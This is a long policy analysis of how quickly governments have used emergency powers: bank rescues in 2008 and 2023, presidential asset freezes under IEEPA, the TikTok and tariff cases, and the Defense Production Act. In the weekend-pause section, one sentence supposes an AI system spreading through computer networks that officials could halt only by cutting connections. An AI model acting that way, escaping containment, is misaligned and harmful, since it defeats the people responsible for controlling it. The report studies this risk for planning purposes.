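The loan came quickly but did not stop the run. The Fed and JPMorgan announced it minutes before 9 a.m. without saying how large it was or how long it would last. Investors took it as "a sign of terminal weakness", according to an official inquiry quoted by the New Bagehot Project, a Yale University collection of case studies on financial crises. JPMorgan was also slow to pay out the money. By the end of the day, officials had told Bear Stearns to find a buyer before markets opened on Monday. On Sunday, JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns for $2 a share, with up to $30 billion of Fed financing. It raised the price to $10 a week later, after shareholders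 protested.

Six months later, officials tried to find a buyer for Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank. They called the heads of the biggest Wall Street firms to the New York Fed on the evening of Friday, September 12. By Sunday, the British bank Barclays was the only serious bidder left. But it needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trades, and British regulators would not waive that requirement. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

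The insurer AIG had warned the New York Fed that same Friday that it was running short of cash. Officials first hoped private banks would lend to it. Rating agencies downgraded AIG on Monday evening, which forced it to hand over billions of dollars more in collateral. The Fed announced a loan of up to $85 billion on Tuesday evening.

Also on Tuesday, the Reserve Primary Fund said its shares were worth only 97 cents because it had lent to Lehman. People had treated money market funds like this one as being as safe as bank accounts, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds. On Friday, September 19, the Treasury promised to guarantee money market funds with up to $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. It did not publish the details until September 29, but withdrawals slowed sharply after the announcement. The guarantee may not have been the only cause, since the Fed announced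 the same day that it would lend against the funds' assets. The Treasury never had to pay a claim.

### The cost of needing Congress

The Fed could lend, but officials wanted to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on bank assets, and no standing power allowed that. Treasury staff had drafted a plan in April 2008, but they did not expect Congress to pass it until a crisis forced the issue. The resulting Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) took over five weeks from proposal to payment:

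- **September 20:** The Treasury sends Congress a three-page draft asking for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets.
- **September 29:** The House rejects the bill by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 falls almost 9 percent that day.
- **October 1:** The Senate passes a revised version.
- **October 3:** The House passes it too, and President George W. Bush signs it.
- **October 14:** The Treasury announces that it will put capital into banks by buying their shares.
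- **October 28:** Eight large banks receive the first $115 billion.

Congress took 13 days to pass the bill, including four because of the failed vote. The Treasury then took another 25 days to pay anyone, partly because it had changed its mind about what to buy. So even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it arrived, the banks might still have waited weeks for capital.

The 13 days gave Congress time to add checks on the Treasury. The first draft would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The final law dropped that clause, released the money in stages, and created a special inspector general to watch how the Treasury spent it. It also barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for any more money market guarantees.

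Officials who already had the legal powers they needed acted much faster in the same weeks. On the morning of the failed House vote, regulators announced that the FDIC would use the systemic risk exception to help Citigroup buy Wachovia, the fourth-largest US bank. The FDIC would guarantee part of a $312 billion pool of Wachovia's assets. Wachovia later found a buyer that didn't need a guarantee.

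Britain committed its money faster than the United States but paid it more slowly. On October 7, 2008, Royal Bank of Scotland told the government it would run out of cash within hours. The Bank of England secretly lent it money that day, and the public did not learn of the loan for more than a year. Before markets opened on October 8, the government announced a package of up to £50 billion in capital, £250 billion in guarantees for bank debt and £200 billion in central bank loans. Ministers did not wait for a new law. Five days later they named three banks that would share £37 billion.

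Royal Bank of Scotland did not receive its capital until December 1, because its shareholders first had to approve the deal and be offered the shares. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the government had promised to buy any shares they didn't take and the secret loans kept the bank open.

### Whether the Fed could have saved Lehman

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed in 2008, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, later said they had no legal way to save Lehman. Section 13(3) allowed only secured loans, and in their view Lehman did not have enough good collateral to borrow what it needed. They argued that AIG did, because it owned valuable insurance companies.

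The economist Laurence Ball disagrees on both the law and the history. *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (Ball 2018) estimates that Lehman needed $84 billion and had at least $114 billion of assets that the Fed would have accepted as collateral. Ball judges what the Fed would have accepted by the standards of the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, a program the Fed had created during the Bear Stearns weekend to lend directly to investment banks.

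Ball argues that officials did not consider the law an obstacle at the time. *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support* (Ball, 2018) finds that they talked at length about lending to Lehman before it failed, but hardly mentioned collateral or legal authority until afterward. According to Niepelt's summary, *Could the Fed have Rescued Lehman Brothers?*, Ball thinks Paulson made the decision to let Lehman fail, although the law gave him no say over Fed loans. Ball believes that political anger about earlier rescues influenced Paulson, and that neither he nor the Fed foresaw how much damage the bankruptcy would do.

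Bernanke has written that he and Paulson were deliberately vague in public right after the bankruptcy because admitting that the Fed was powerless could have frightened markets further. This explains their public statements, but not why they said so little about collateral in private.

Ball's historical claim is therefore stronger than his legal one. The legal question depends on what Lehman's assets were worth in a panic, which nobody could know that weekend, and the law let the Fed decide whether a loan was properly secured. A loan might also have failed without a buyer for the firm, as the first Bear Stearns loan did. Still, two days after refusing to rescue Lehman, the Fed lent AIG almost exactly the amount Ball thinks Lehman needed. If officials had wanted to lend to Lehman, they would probably have concluded that the law allowed it.

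Broader emergency powers might have saved Lehman if Bernanke and Paulson are right that the government lacked the authority to rescue it, but such powers would have made no difference if Ball is right that officials chose not to.

### How Congress narrowed the powers

Congress responded to the rescues by restricting the Fed's emergency lending. In 2008, the Fed could lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" that met the law's conditions. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limits lending under section 13(3) to programs open to a broad group of borrowers, forbids loans to insolvent firms, and requires the Treasury secretary's approval. The Bear Stearns and AIG loans would be illegal today, and the Fed acknowledged in a 2015 letter that it could no longer lend to keep one failing firm out of bankruptcy.

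The act also limited the systemic risk exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over. In 2008, officials had interpreted the exception broadly to guarantee the new debt of healthy banks.

The Dodd-Frank Act gave the FDIC a way to take over and wind down a failing financial company that is not a bank. If the company objects, a judge has 24 hours to rule, and the takeover goes ahead automatically if the judge misses the deadline. No administration has used this power, so nobody knows how well it would work over a weekend.

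Some Republicans wanted to go further, and the House twice passed bills to restrict section 13(3) again. Janet Yellen, then the Fed chair, said the bills would "essentially repeal" the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*. Supporters of tighter limits worry about moral hazard, where people take more risks because they expect a rescue. The Congressional Research Service also warns that officials with broad powers may intervene before anyone has shown a need.

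### Silicon Valley Bank

The bank failures of March 2023 tested the narrower powers. Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and about 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. All times below are Washington time.

- **Wednesday, March 8, evening:** The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital.
- **Thursday, March 9:** Customers ask to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits.
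- **Friday, March 10, 11:15 a.m.:** California closes the bank and appoints the FDIC to run it.
- **Saturday, March 11:** Staff at the Fed start drafting a recommendation to use the systemic risk exception.
- **Sunday, March 12, 1:30 p.m.:** The Fed's board meets to approve the recommendation.
- **5:20 p.m.:** The FDIC's board has approved its own.
- **5:56 p.m.:** Yellen, now Treasury secretary, signs off after consulting the president.
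- **6:15 p.m.:** The agencies announce that all depositors will get their money.
- **Monday, March 13:** The bank reopens under FDIC control.

The guarantee came 54 hours after the closure. Three agencies and the president had to agree, but the formal approvals took less than four and a half hours. Officials spent most of the time deciding what to do, according to a chronology by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The FDIC spent part of Sunday collecting bids for the bank, but the only valid bid did not meet the agency's requirement to use the cheapest method of resolving a failed bank.

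The Fed also announced a new lending program that evening. It was open to all eligible banks, as Dodd-Frank requires, and accepted their bonds as collateral at face value even if the market price had fallen. The Treasury backed it with $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Officials had prepared the program alongside the guarantee, so Dodd-Frank's extra conditions do not seem to have delayed them much.

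A faster loan on Thursday might have kept the bank open longer. *Lender of Last Resort* (Scott and Kortje, 2025) describes how the bank tried to move $20 billion of bonds to the Fed as collateral. The Fed first required a test transfer, which could not be done before its transfer system closed at 7 p.m., and it declined to extend the deadline. The Fed's board reportedly had not heard of the run until 3 p.m. By the time the bonds arrived on Friday morning, the bank expected another $100 billion of withdrawals.

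Scott and Kortje think the Fed could have lent far more, because the bank had plenty of assets. But $20 billion would have covered only a fifth of the withdrawals expected on Friday. Meeting the deadline would probably not have been enough unless news of the loan had also calmed depositors. The Fed did extend its hours for Signature Bank on Friday, but Signature failed on Sunday.

The guarantee seems to have worked for most of the banking system. A later GAO study found that it probably helped prevent further instability, and that most financial conditions appeared to stabilize by the end of March. The guarantee did not save First Republic, another California bank, which lost over $100 billion in deposits in the first quarter and failed on May 1. The FDIC puts the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from other banks.

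The response was slow when measured from the first warning. Examiners found problems in 2020, 2021 and 2022 with how Silicon Valley Bank managed interest rate risk, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. The Federal Reserve called its supervision "too deliberative" in its own review.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had suffered years of scandals and a severe run in October 2022. On Wednesday, March 15, 2023, the chairman of its largest shareholder ruled out investing more money. Customers withdrew 13.2 billion Swiss francs that day, almost five times as much as on Tuesday.

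Swiss officials decided that evening that the bank could not survive alone, and reportedly told its leaders to merge with its rival UBS by Sunday. The officials still had to keep it open for two business days. "We needed enough firepower to make it through the weekend," the central bank's vice president later said, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Switzerland*.

On Thursday Credit Suisse borrowed 48 billion francs through existing programs. It was running out of acceptable collateral, so the same day the Swiss cabinet issued an emergency ordinance letting the central bank lend without the usual collateral. Credit Suisse borrowed 20 billion francs that way on Friday. On Sunday, March 19, UBS agreed to buy it for about $3.25 billion. The ordinance removed the need for a shareholder vote, a requirement that had helped block the Barclays bid for Lehman.

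The cabinet had to improvise these powers because a permanent law for state-backed emergency loans was not yet in place. A government working group had already warned in 2019 that existing emergency measures could not save either of the two big banks from a run, according to The Irish Times' *Swiss regulators voiced concerns in 2019 about ability to save Credit Suisse* (2023).

Parliament and the courts reviewed the rescue afterwards. In April 2023, the lower house refused to endorse the state's guarantees, but the government had already committed to them. As part of the rescue, the regulator had wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025, two and a half years later, that this was unlawful, and the regulator appealed. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the bank's own leaders for its collapse and found that no misconduct by the authorities had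 caused it.

### Why weekends help, and why they may help less

Officials settled the rescues of Bear Stearns, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse on Sundays, before markets reopened. About 52 hours pass between the end of stock trading in New York on Friday and the start in Tokyo on Monday morning. The large payment systems that banks use are also closed for most of that time, so customers who panic cannot move most of their money out. The weekend therefore gives officials a long pause without anyone having to order a trading halt.

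A weekend rescue does not prevent all the harm. Some companies with accounts at Silicon Valley Bank could not pay their staff that Friday, and a few sold their claims on the bank for 90 cents on the dollar. Cryptocurrencies trade all weekend, and USDC, a digital token meant to be worth exactly $1, fell below 90 cents on Saturday because its issuer had $3.3 billion in the bank. It recovered after the guarantee.

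The pause also only helps if the bank lasts until Friday evening, and recent runs have been much faster. The table's figures are from the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). The last column is the share withdrawn divided by the number of business days.

| Bank | Run began | Deposits or funding withdrawn | Business days | Average per day |
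|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Signature Bank | March 2023 | 20% | 1 | 20% |

Suppose a bank has enough cash to pay out 10 percent of its deposits. At Washington Mutual's pace, it would last almost 12 business days, long enough to include two weekends. At Continental's pace, it would last just over two days and reach a weekend only if the run began on a Thursday or Friday. At Silicon Valley Bank's pace, it would run out of cash by lunchtime on the first day and would not reach a weekend even if the run began on a Friday.

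Many regulators blame technology for the change. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the Swiss regulator FINMA, describes a "digital bank run" and recommends that plans for failing banks allow for faster ones. The St. Louis Fed essay is more skeptical, because large companies, which withdraw most of the money in a run, could already do so electronically by the late 1970s. It estimates that newer technology lets smaller customers withdraw hours or perhaps a day or two sooner, and gives more weight to how closely depositors were connected. Silicon Valley Bank's customers shared investors, who told them to withdraw their money. Phones and group chats helped spread that advice, so technology may have sped up the run more by spreading panic than by making withdrawals faster.

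The weekend pause in payments may also get shorter. In July 2023 the Fed launched FedNow, a payment system that runs 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Scott and Kortje recommend longer hours for the systems that move collateral, so that a bank can get an emergency loan late in the day. Longer hours would have helped on March 9, but if ordinary payments ran longer too, customers would have more time to withdraw money. Regulators could avoid this by extending the hours only for emergency lending.

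Officials facing an AI system spreading through computer networks could not count on such a pause, because the networks keep running over the weekend. To get time to negotiate, they would first have to create a pause, for instance by cutting connections.

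## Freezing assets and blocking transactions by presidential order

A US president can freeze foreign assets without waiting for banks to close for the weekend. Early on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages, Iran announced that it would withdraw its money from American banks. Shortly after 8 a.m. in Washington, before the banks opened, President Jimmy Carter signed an order that froze about $12 billion in Iranian government property.

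Carter was the first president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Congress wrote it to replace most peacetime uses of the older Trading with the Enemy Act, which Roosevelt used to close the banks in 1933. IEEPA is now the legal basis for most US economic sanctions, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026).

### How a freeze works

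An IEEPA freeze goes through four steps:

1. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad.
2. The president signs an executive order describing whose property to freeze or which transactions to ban. It can take effect at once. The president must consult Congress beforehand if possible and report to it immediately afterward.
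3. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) names the people and organizations that fit the description. It can keep adding names for years under the same emergency.
4. Banks, and anyone else under US jurisdiction who holds the named party's property, must block it immediately. They keep the money but refuse to pay it out, and they have 10 business days to report it.

Owners of blocked property keep title to it but cannot use or sell it without a license. Since 2001 the president has also been able to take ownership of foreign property, but only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* finds only one apparent use of that power, against Iraqi government funds in March 2003.

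OFAC does not have to warn the owner or hold a hearing before a freeze. Courts have generally accepted this, because an owner who knew a freeze was coming could move the money first. Banks have a strong reason to comply quickly, since they can face civil penalties even for accidental violations, and deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for violating US sanctions.

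Presidents use IEEPA often. The September 2025 update of the Congressional Research Service report, by Casey, Rennack and Elsea, counts 77 national emergencies that invoked it, 46 of them still in effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists two more from January 2026, concerning Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba. Carter's Iranian emergency is still in force.

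### How fast four freezes took effect

The table measures each delay from the event that led to the freeze. All times are Washington time.

| Target | Trigger | Freeze took legal effect | Delay | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Embassy seizure, November 4, 1979 | November 14, 1979 | 10 days | About $12 billion |
| Iraq and occupied Kuwait | Invasion, evening of August 1, 1990 | About 5 a.m. on August 2, 1990 | About 10 hours | About $1.9 billion of Iraqi state money by 2003, plus Kuwait's US holdings |
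| Terrorist finance | Attacks, September 11, 2001 | 12:01 a.m. on September 24, 2001 | Almost 13 days | More than $33 million in the United States by late December |
| Russia's central bank | Invasion of Ukraine, February 23, 2022 | February 28, 2022 | Under 5 days | About $300 billion worldwide |

Authorization took very little of this time. President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser brought him the Iraq order before dawn, and he signed it immediately. In the other cases, most of the delay was spent deciding what to do. Carter responded within a few hours of Iran's announcement that it would withdraw its money.

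In two of the cases, a president had also declared a relevant emergency before the event. The Russian freeze relied on an emergency that President Joe Biden had declared in April 2021, ten months before the invasion, so the Treasury only had to issue a directive. Before September 11, President Bill Clinton had declared an emergency over Middle East terrorism in 1995 and added Osama bin Laden to it in August 1998. President George W. Bush's order after the attacks was much broader, covering anyone who supported terrorism.

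Waiting for allies delayed the Russian freeze but made it far larger. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada announced on Saturday, February 26, that they would restrict Russia's central bank's use of its reserves. The Treasury issued its directive on Monday before American markets opened. US officials said they had hurried because allies had seen the central bank trying to move assets over the weekend. The announcement gave Russia two days' warning, but as with the bank rescues, most large payment systems were closed for most of that time.

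### What the freezes caught and what escaped

A freeze can take legal effect in minutes but still do little, because it works only if someone under the government's jurisdiction controls the property and knows whose it is.

A freeze depends on knowing the right names, as bin Laden's case shows. The US had frozen his assets three years before the September 11 attacks, but the hijackers held American bank accounts in their own names. None of those names was on a sanctions list, so the banks had nothing to block. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the whole plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, so a similar attack would need only a small sum to escape the freeze. The $33 million blocked by that December is therefore weak evidence of whether the new order prevented an attack.

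The freeze on Russia's reserves was huge, but the United States could have done little of it alone. Russia had about $640 billion in reserves and had spent years moving them out of dollars. Only around $5 billion of the frozen money was in the United States. Most of the rest was in Europe, mainly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks. Russia kept control of its gold, which it stored at home, and its Chinese currency.

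The freeze cut off the Russian central bank's access to its savings within days, but it didn't end the war. The ruble lost almost a third of its value on the first day, then recovered within about two months, after the central bank doubled interest rates and restricted how much money people could take out of the country. Western governments had also left most energy payments legal to protect their own supplies. In 2022 Russia earned over $220 billion more from abroad than it paid out, equal to nearly three-quarters of the frozen reserves.

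The Iranian and Iraqi freezes both kept money out of reach, but neither quickly ended the crisis that prompted it. Carter's order kept Iran from withdrawing its money, which became a bargaining chip, but the hostages did not come home until January 1981, 14 months later. Iran got part of its money back under the deal that freed them. The 1990 freeze kept Iraq away from Kuwait's American investments, but Iraqi troops took the gold and cash in Kuwait's central bank. Iraq's army left Kuwait only after a war.

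Freezes therefore seem most useful for quickly stopping an opponent from moving money that officials have already located. Making the opponent change course usually takes much longer and may never happen.

### Freezing the wrong property

Freezing assets quickly also harms people whom officials target by mistake, because they can object only after losing access to their money. Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, spent years trying to find out why OFAC had frozen its assets. In the four years before OFAC renewed its decision, it gave the charity only one document supporting the freeze. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that this had violated the charity's right to a fair process, but upheld the renewed decision because it thought better access to the evidence would not have changed the result.

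The court in that case acknowledged that such a decision leaves an American organization "financially defunct" for as long as it lasts. Another court found a freeze on a charity unreasonable because OFAC had time to get a warrant but did not. That seems a fair way to balance speed against the risk of error, since an emergency may justify skipping a hearing on the first day but hardly justifies withholding the reasons for four years.

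Such rulings are unusual. The Congressional Research Service reports that most legal challenges to IEEPA measures have failed and that the successful ones have not seriously weakened the sanctions system.

### Limits written into the law

IEEPA applies only if the threat comes largely from outside the United States and, for most measures, the property or transaction involves some foreign interest. Congress meant this to keep presidents from using the law to run the domestic economy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the limit has weakened as the economy has become more global, since few transactions today involve no foreign interest. But the law would still not cover a purely domestic threat, however urgent.

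The law also limits what the president can block, even in an emergency. The most important limit is an exemption for information, including publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. Congress added it in 1988 after the government seized magazines from countries under embargo, and in 1994 extended it to any "format or medium of transmission". A separate exemption protects personal communication that does not transfer anything of value. The president also cannot normally block donations of food, clothing or medicine meant to relieve suffering.

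Software does not automatically qualify for the law's exemption for information. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian organizations, accepting an OFAC rule that the exemption does not cover material that has not yet been created when the deal is made. A lower court has held that the exemption does not protect software subject to export controls.

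Some software may fall outside IEEPA because nobody owns it. In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from and that North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen funds. Parts of it were programs on a public network that nobody, including its developers, could change or shut down. A court upheld the sanctions in 2023, but an appeals court ruled in November 2024 that those programs were not property, so OFAC could not block them. The programs had kept running under the sanctions, so the ruling arguably changed less than it seemed to.

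### The TikTok and WeChat orders

The exemptions defeated one of the best-known uses of IEEPA. On August 6, 2020, President Donald Trump signed orders against two Chinese-owned apps, the messaging app WeChat and the short-video app TikTok, which had over 100 million American users. He argued that China's government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. Most of the dates below come from *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), an opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

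- **September 18, 2020:** The Commerce Department lists the business transactions it will ban. TikTok sues the same day.
- **Night of September 19:** A judge in California blocks the WeChat ban, hours before it is due to begin.
- **September 27:** A judge in Washington blocks the removal of TikTok from app stores, also with hours to spare.
- **October 30:** A judge in Pennsylvania blocks all the TikTok bans. Most of them were due to begin on November 12.
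- **December 7:** The judge in Washington blocks them all too.
- **June 9, 2021:** Biden revokes both orders.

The government argued that it was banning only dealings between businesses, such as web hosting, and that users could still share what they liked. The judges answered that users could not share anything on the app once it stopped working. IEEPA forbids the president to regulate information even "indirectly", and the judge in Pennsylvania thought the effect on users was far too direct to be a side effect. The WeChat ruling rested on free speech instead. The judge in that case found only modest evidence that WeChat itself was a threat, and noted that the government had narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices.

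The delay before Trump's bans took effect gave the courts time to step in, as it had with the 2021 vaccine rule for large employers. His orders allowed 45 days before any ban began, and the Commerce Department postponed most of the TikTok bans until November to leave time for a sale of the app. A freeze that takes effect at 5 a.m. leaves no time for anyone to step in first.

After IEEPA proved insufficient to ban TikTok, Congress passed a law in April 2024 requiring the app's Chinese parent company to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, more than four years after Trump's first order.

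### The 2025 tariffs

Courts were much slower to stop Trump's tariffs. On February 1, 2025, he became the first president to use IEEPA for tariffs, announcing them on Canada, Mexico and China and citing emergencies that mostly concerned illegal drugs. On April 2 he declared the trade deficit an emergency and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every country.

On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports, and the government argued that this included taxing them. The majority disagreed because the government could not name any other federal law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The dissenters replied that a tariff is an ordinary way to regulate imports, and that an appeals court had read the same words that way in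 1975, two years before Congress reused them in IEEPA. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out both arguments.

The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs 384 days after they were first announced. A trade court had ruled against them in May 2025, but the courts let the government keep collecting them during its appeals. By the time the government lost, it had collected over $200 billion, and the Supreme Court did not say whether or how to refund the money, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*.

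The courts stopped the TikTok ban but let the tariffs continue, possibly because the government can refund money but nobody can give users back months of lost conversation. In both cases, the president's power turned out to be narrower than he had said, but importers still had to pay an illegal tax for over a year.

Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs on the day of the ruling and announced a 10 percent surcharge under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. No president had used that section before, according to Textiles and Trade (2026). The section allows a surcharge for only 150 days unless Congress extends it.

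The decision seems not to affect asset freezes. Cleary Trade Watch concludes that the president's sanctions power is mostly untouched, and the majority described IEEPA's other powers, such as those to "block" and "prohibit", as the usual tools for sanctioning foreigners. Three of the six justices in the majority also said that a president needs clear permission from Congress for measures with such enormous economic effects. That part of the opinion is not binding, but it could be a warning to a president who wants to use IEEPA for something new and very expensive.

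### Identifying foreign cloud customers

An IEEPA order can also be slow even when courts don't intervene. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, Trump signed an order aimed at foreign hackers who rent American cloud computers and disappear before investigators can trace them. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

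The department asked for preliminary comments that September but did not propose the rule until January 29, 2024, three years after the order and about two and a half years after the deadline. By then Biden had added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful AI models that could help hackers. The rule was still unfinished when he left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked the AI order that contained Biden's addition, but the Brennan Center does not list the 2021 order as revoked.

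The order drew its legal authority from the 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity, but the department still had to design a new system for a whole industry. It had to decide which companies to cover, what evidence of identity to accept and how to treat customers who buy through resellers. A freeze avoids this work because banks already check their customers' identities and compare payments with OFAC's list. Cloud companies must obey sanctions too, but they had no comparable duty to find out who was renting their machines. A freeze on a hacker's account would take effect as quickly as any other, but it might miss the hacker if he had signed up under a false name.

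## Producing what is missing: the Defense Production Act and Operation Warp Speed

A freeze can work within hours because the money is already in a bank. When a crisis calls for ventilators, masks or vaccines, somebody may have to make them first. Here, a mobilization means an effort to produce or deliver something that does not yet exist in the quantity needed. The best-known American mobilizations of 2020 took weeks or months to deliver anything, and months to deliver enough.

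The main US law for mobilization is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The original act had seven parts, or titles, of which three remain. Congress let the other four expire in 1953, including those granting powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

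| Part | What the government can do |
|---|---|
| Title I | Put chosen orders first in line (priorities) and direct how companies distribute scarce goods (allocations) |
| Title III | Pay companies to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies |
| Title VII | Survey companies about what they can produce, and let competitors coordinate under voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law |

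Agencies use Title I regularly. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) counts more than 2.5 million priority ratings from 2018 to 2024, many of them on routine military purchases such as aircraft and ships. The act's definition of national defense also covers energy, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness, so officials can use the same ratings after a hurricane or in a pandemic.

Title III is slower because the government has to find money for it. Before the government can subsidize a product or promise to buy it, the president must normally determine personally that the act's conditions are met, and officials must notify Congress. Spending more than $50 million on one shortage requires an act of Congress. The president can waive most of these steps in a national emergency, but the program still needs funding. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion since fiscal year 2020,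 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and $10 billion of that came from one pandemic law in 2021.

Voluntary agreements under Title VII also start with a presidential finding. On June 11, 2026, President Donald Trump told the defense secretary that conditions might pose "a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The act requires a finding in those words before officials can start negotiating these agreements with industry.

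### One rated order from agency to supplier

Suppose a hurricane cuts power to dozens of hospitals, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needs 200 large generators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a training guide from part of the Commerce Department, sets out the rules for such an order:

1. FEMA writes an order with a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is rated. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date.
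2. The generator maker normally has 15 working days to accept or reject the order, or 10 if it has the highest rating. After a disaster, FEMA can shorten this to six hours.
3. The company must accept if it normally sells generators and can meet the date. If it can't, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot refuse because of unrated orders it has already accepted, or charge FEMA more than other customers.
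4. The company postpones any unrated orders that would delay FEMA's.
5. It puts the same rating on its own orders for engines and other parts, and its suppliers do the same with theirs.

The paperwork could take less than a day, but the rating doesn't speed up the factory. If the company has 50 generators in stock and builds 10 a day, FEMA waits 15 days for the last one, and the other customers wait longer.

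Mistakes on the form can also cause delays. An order that lacks one of the four elements has no priority, and a company that delays other customers' orders to fill it has no protection against their claims, according to a guide from the Department of Commerce (2025). Ratings have no force outside the United States, so a foreign engine maker could ignore one. Companies also need specific permission to use ratings to buy production equipment or materials for expanding a plant, which are often the most needed purchases in a mobilization.

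A company may refuse a rated order for something it does not supply, so it is unclear how far Title I lets officials force a company to do something new, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic in 2026.

### A law that keeps expiring

As of December 5, 2026, most of the DPA is due to expire on December 11. A stopgap law moved the date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed it on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

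Congress has let the act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably still place rated orders under existing contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Some sections, including the one on voluntary agreements, never expire. If a crisis began during a lapse, officials could still have to wait for Congress before using a power they had relied on for 75 years.

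A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the law to 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill would allow priority ratings only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would cause little delay in a crisis, because a president can declare an emergency the same day. The bill would also remove the need for an act of Congress when Title III spending on one shortage exceeds $50 million, which could save far more time than the limit would add.

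Recent uses of Title III show that funding can take months to follow a decision. In April 2026 Trump issued a series of determinations on energy, including one that capacity to move, process and store natural gas, including liquefied gas, was essential to national defense. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported new funding for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The same month, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries. Experts doubted that this would raise fuel production and lower prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Officials were still announcing the funding six months after the determinations, and construction takes longer.

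### Ventilators, masks and infant formula

The best-known use of the DPA in the pandemic was an order to General Motors (GM) to make ventilators. Trump had invoked the act for medical supplies on March 18, 2020, but did not use it against a named company until nine days later.

- **March 20:** GM and Ventec, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, announce that they will work together.
- **March 27:** Trump tells the health secretary to use the DPA to make GM accept ventilator contracts.
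- **April 8:** The health department signs a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators.
- **April 17:** GM and Ventec ship their first machines.
- **End of August:** They finish the order.

The first ventilators arrived three weeks after Trump's order and the last about five months after it. The contract required only 6,132 machines by June 1, and daily deaths in the first American wave had already peaked in April. Many of the ventilators went into the national stockpile.

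Trump's order probably saved little time at GM, which had already been working with Ventec for a week. The health department's rules, like the Commerce Department's, let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, so GM might have been able to refuse the contract. The priority rating probably helped more further down the supply chain, where GM and Ventec needed hundreds of different parts that other ventilator makers also wanted.

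Masks arrived in bulk mainly because they already existed elsewhere. On April 2, Trump told officials to use the DPA to get masks from 3M. Four days later, the company agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its own factory in China. GAO gives the same figure for respirators on rated contracts, so that total seems to consist of 3M's imports. Nearly all of them had arrived by September. A $133 million program to expand production at three US companies aimed to add about 39 million masks over 90 days.

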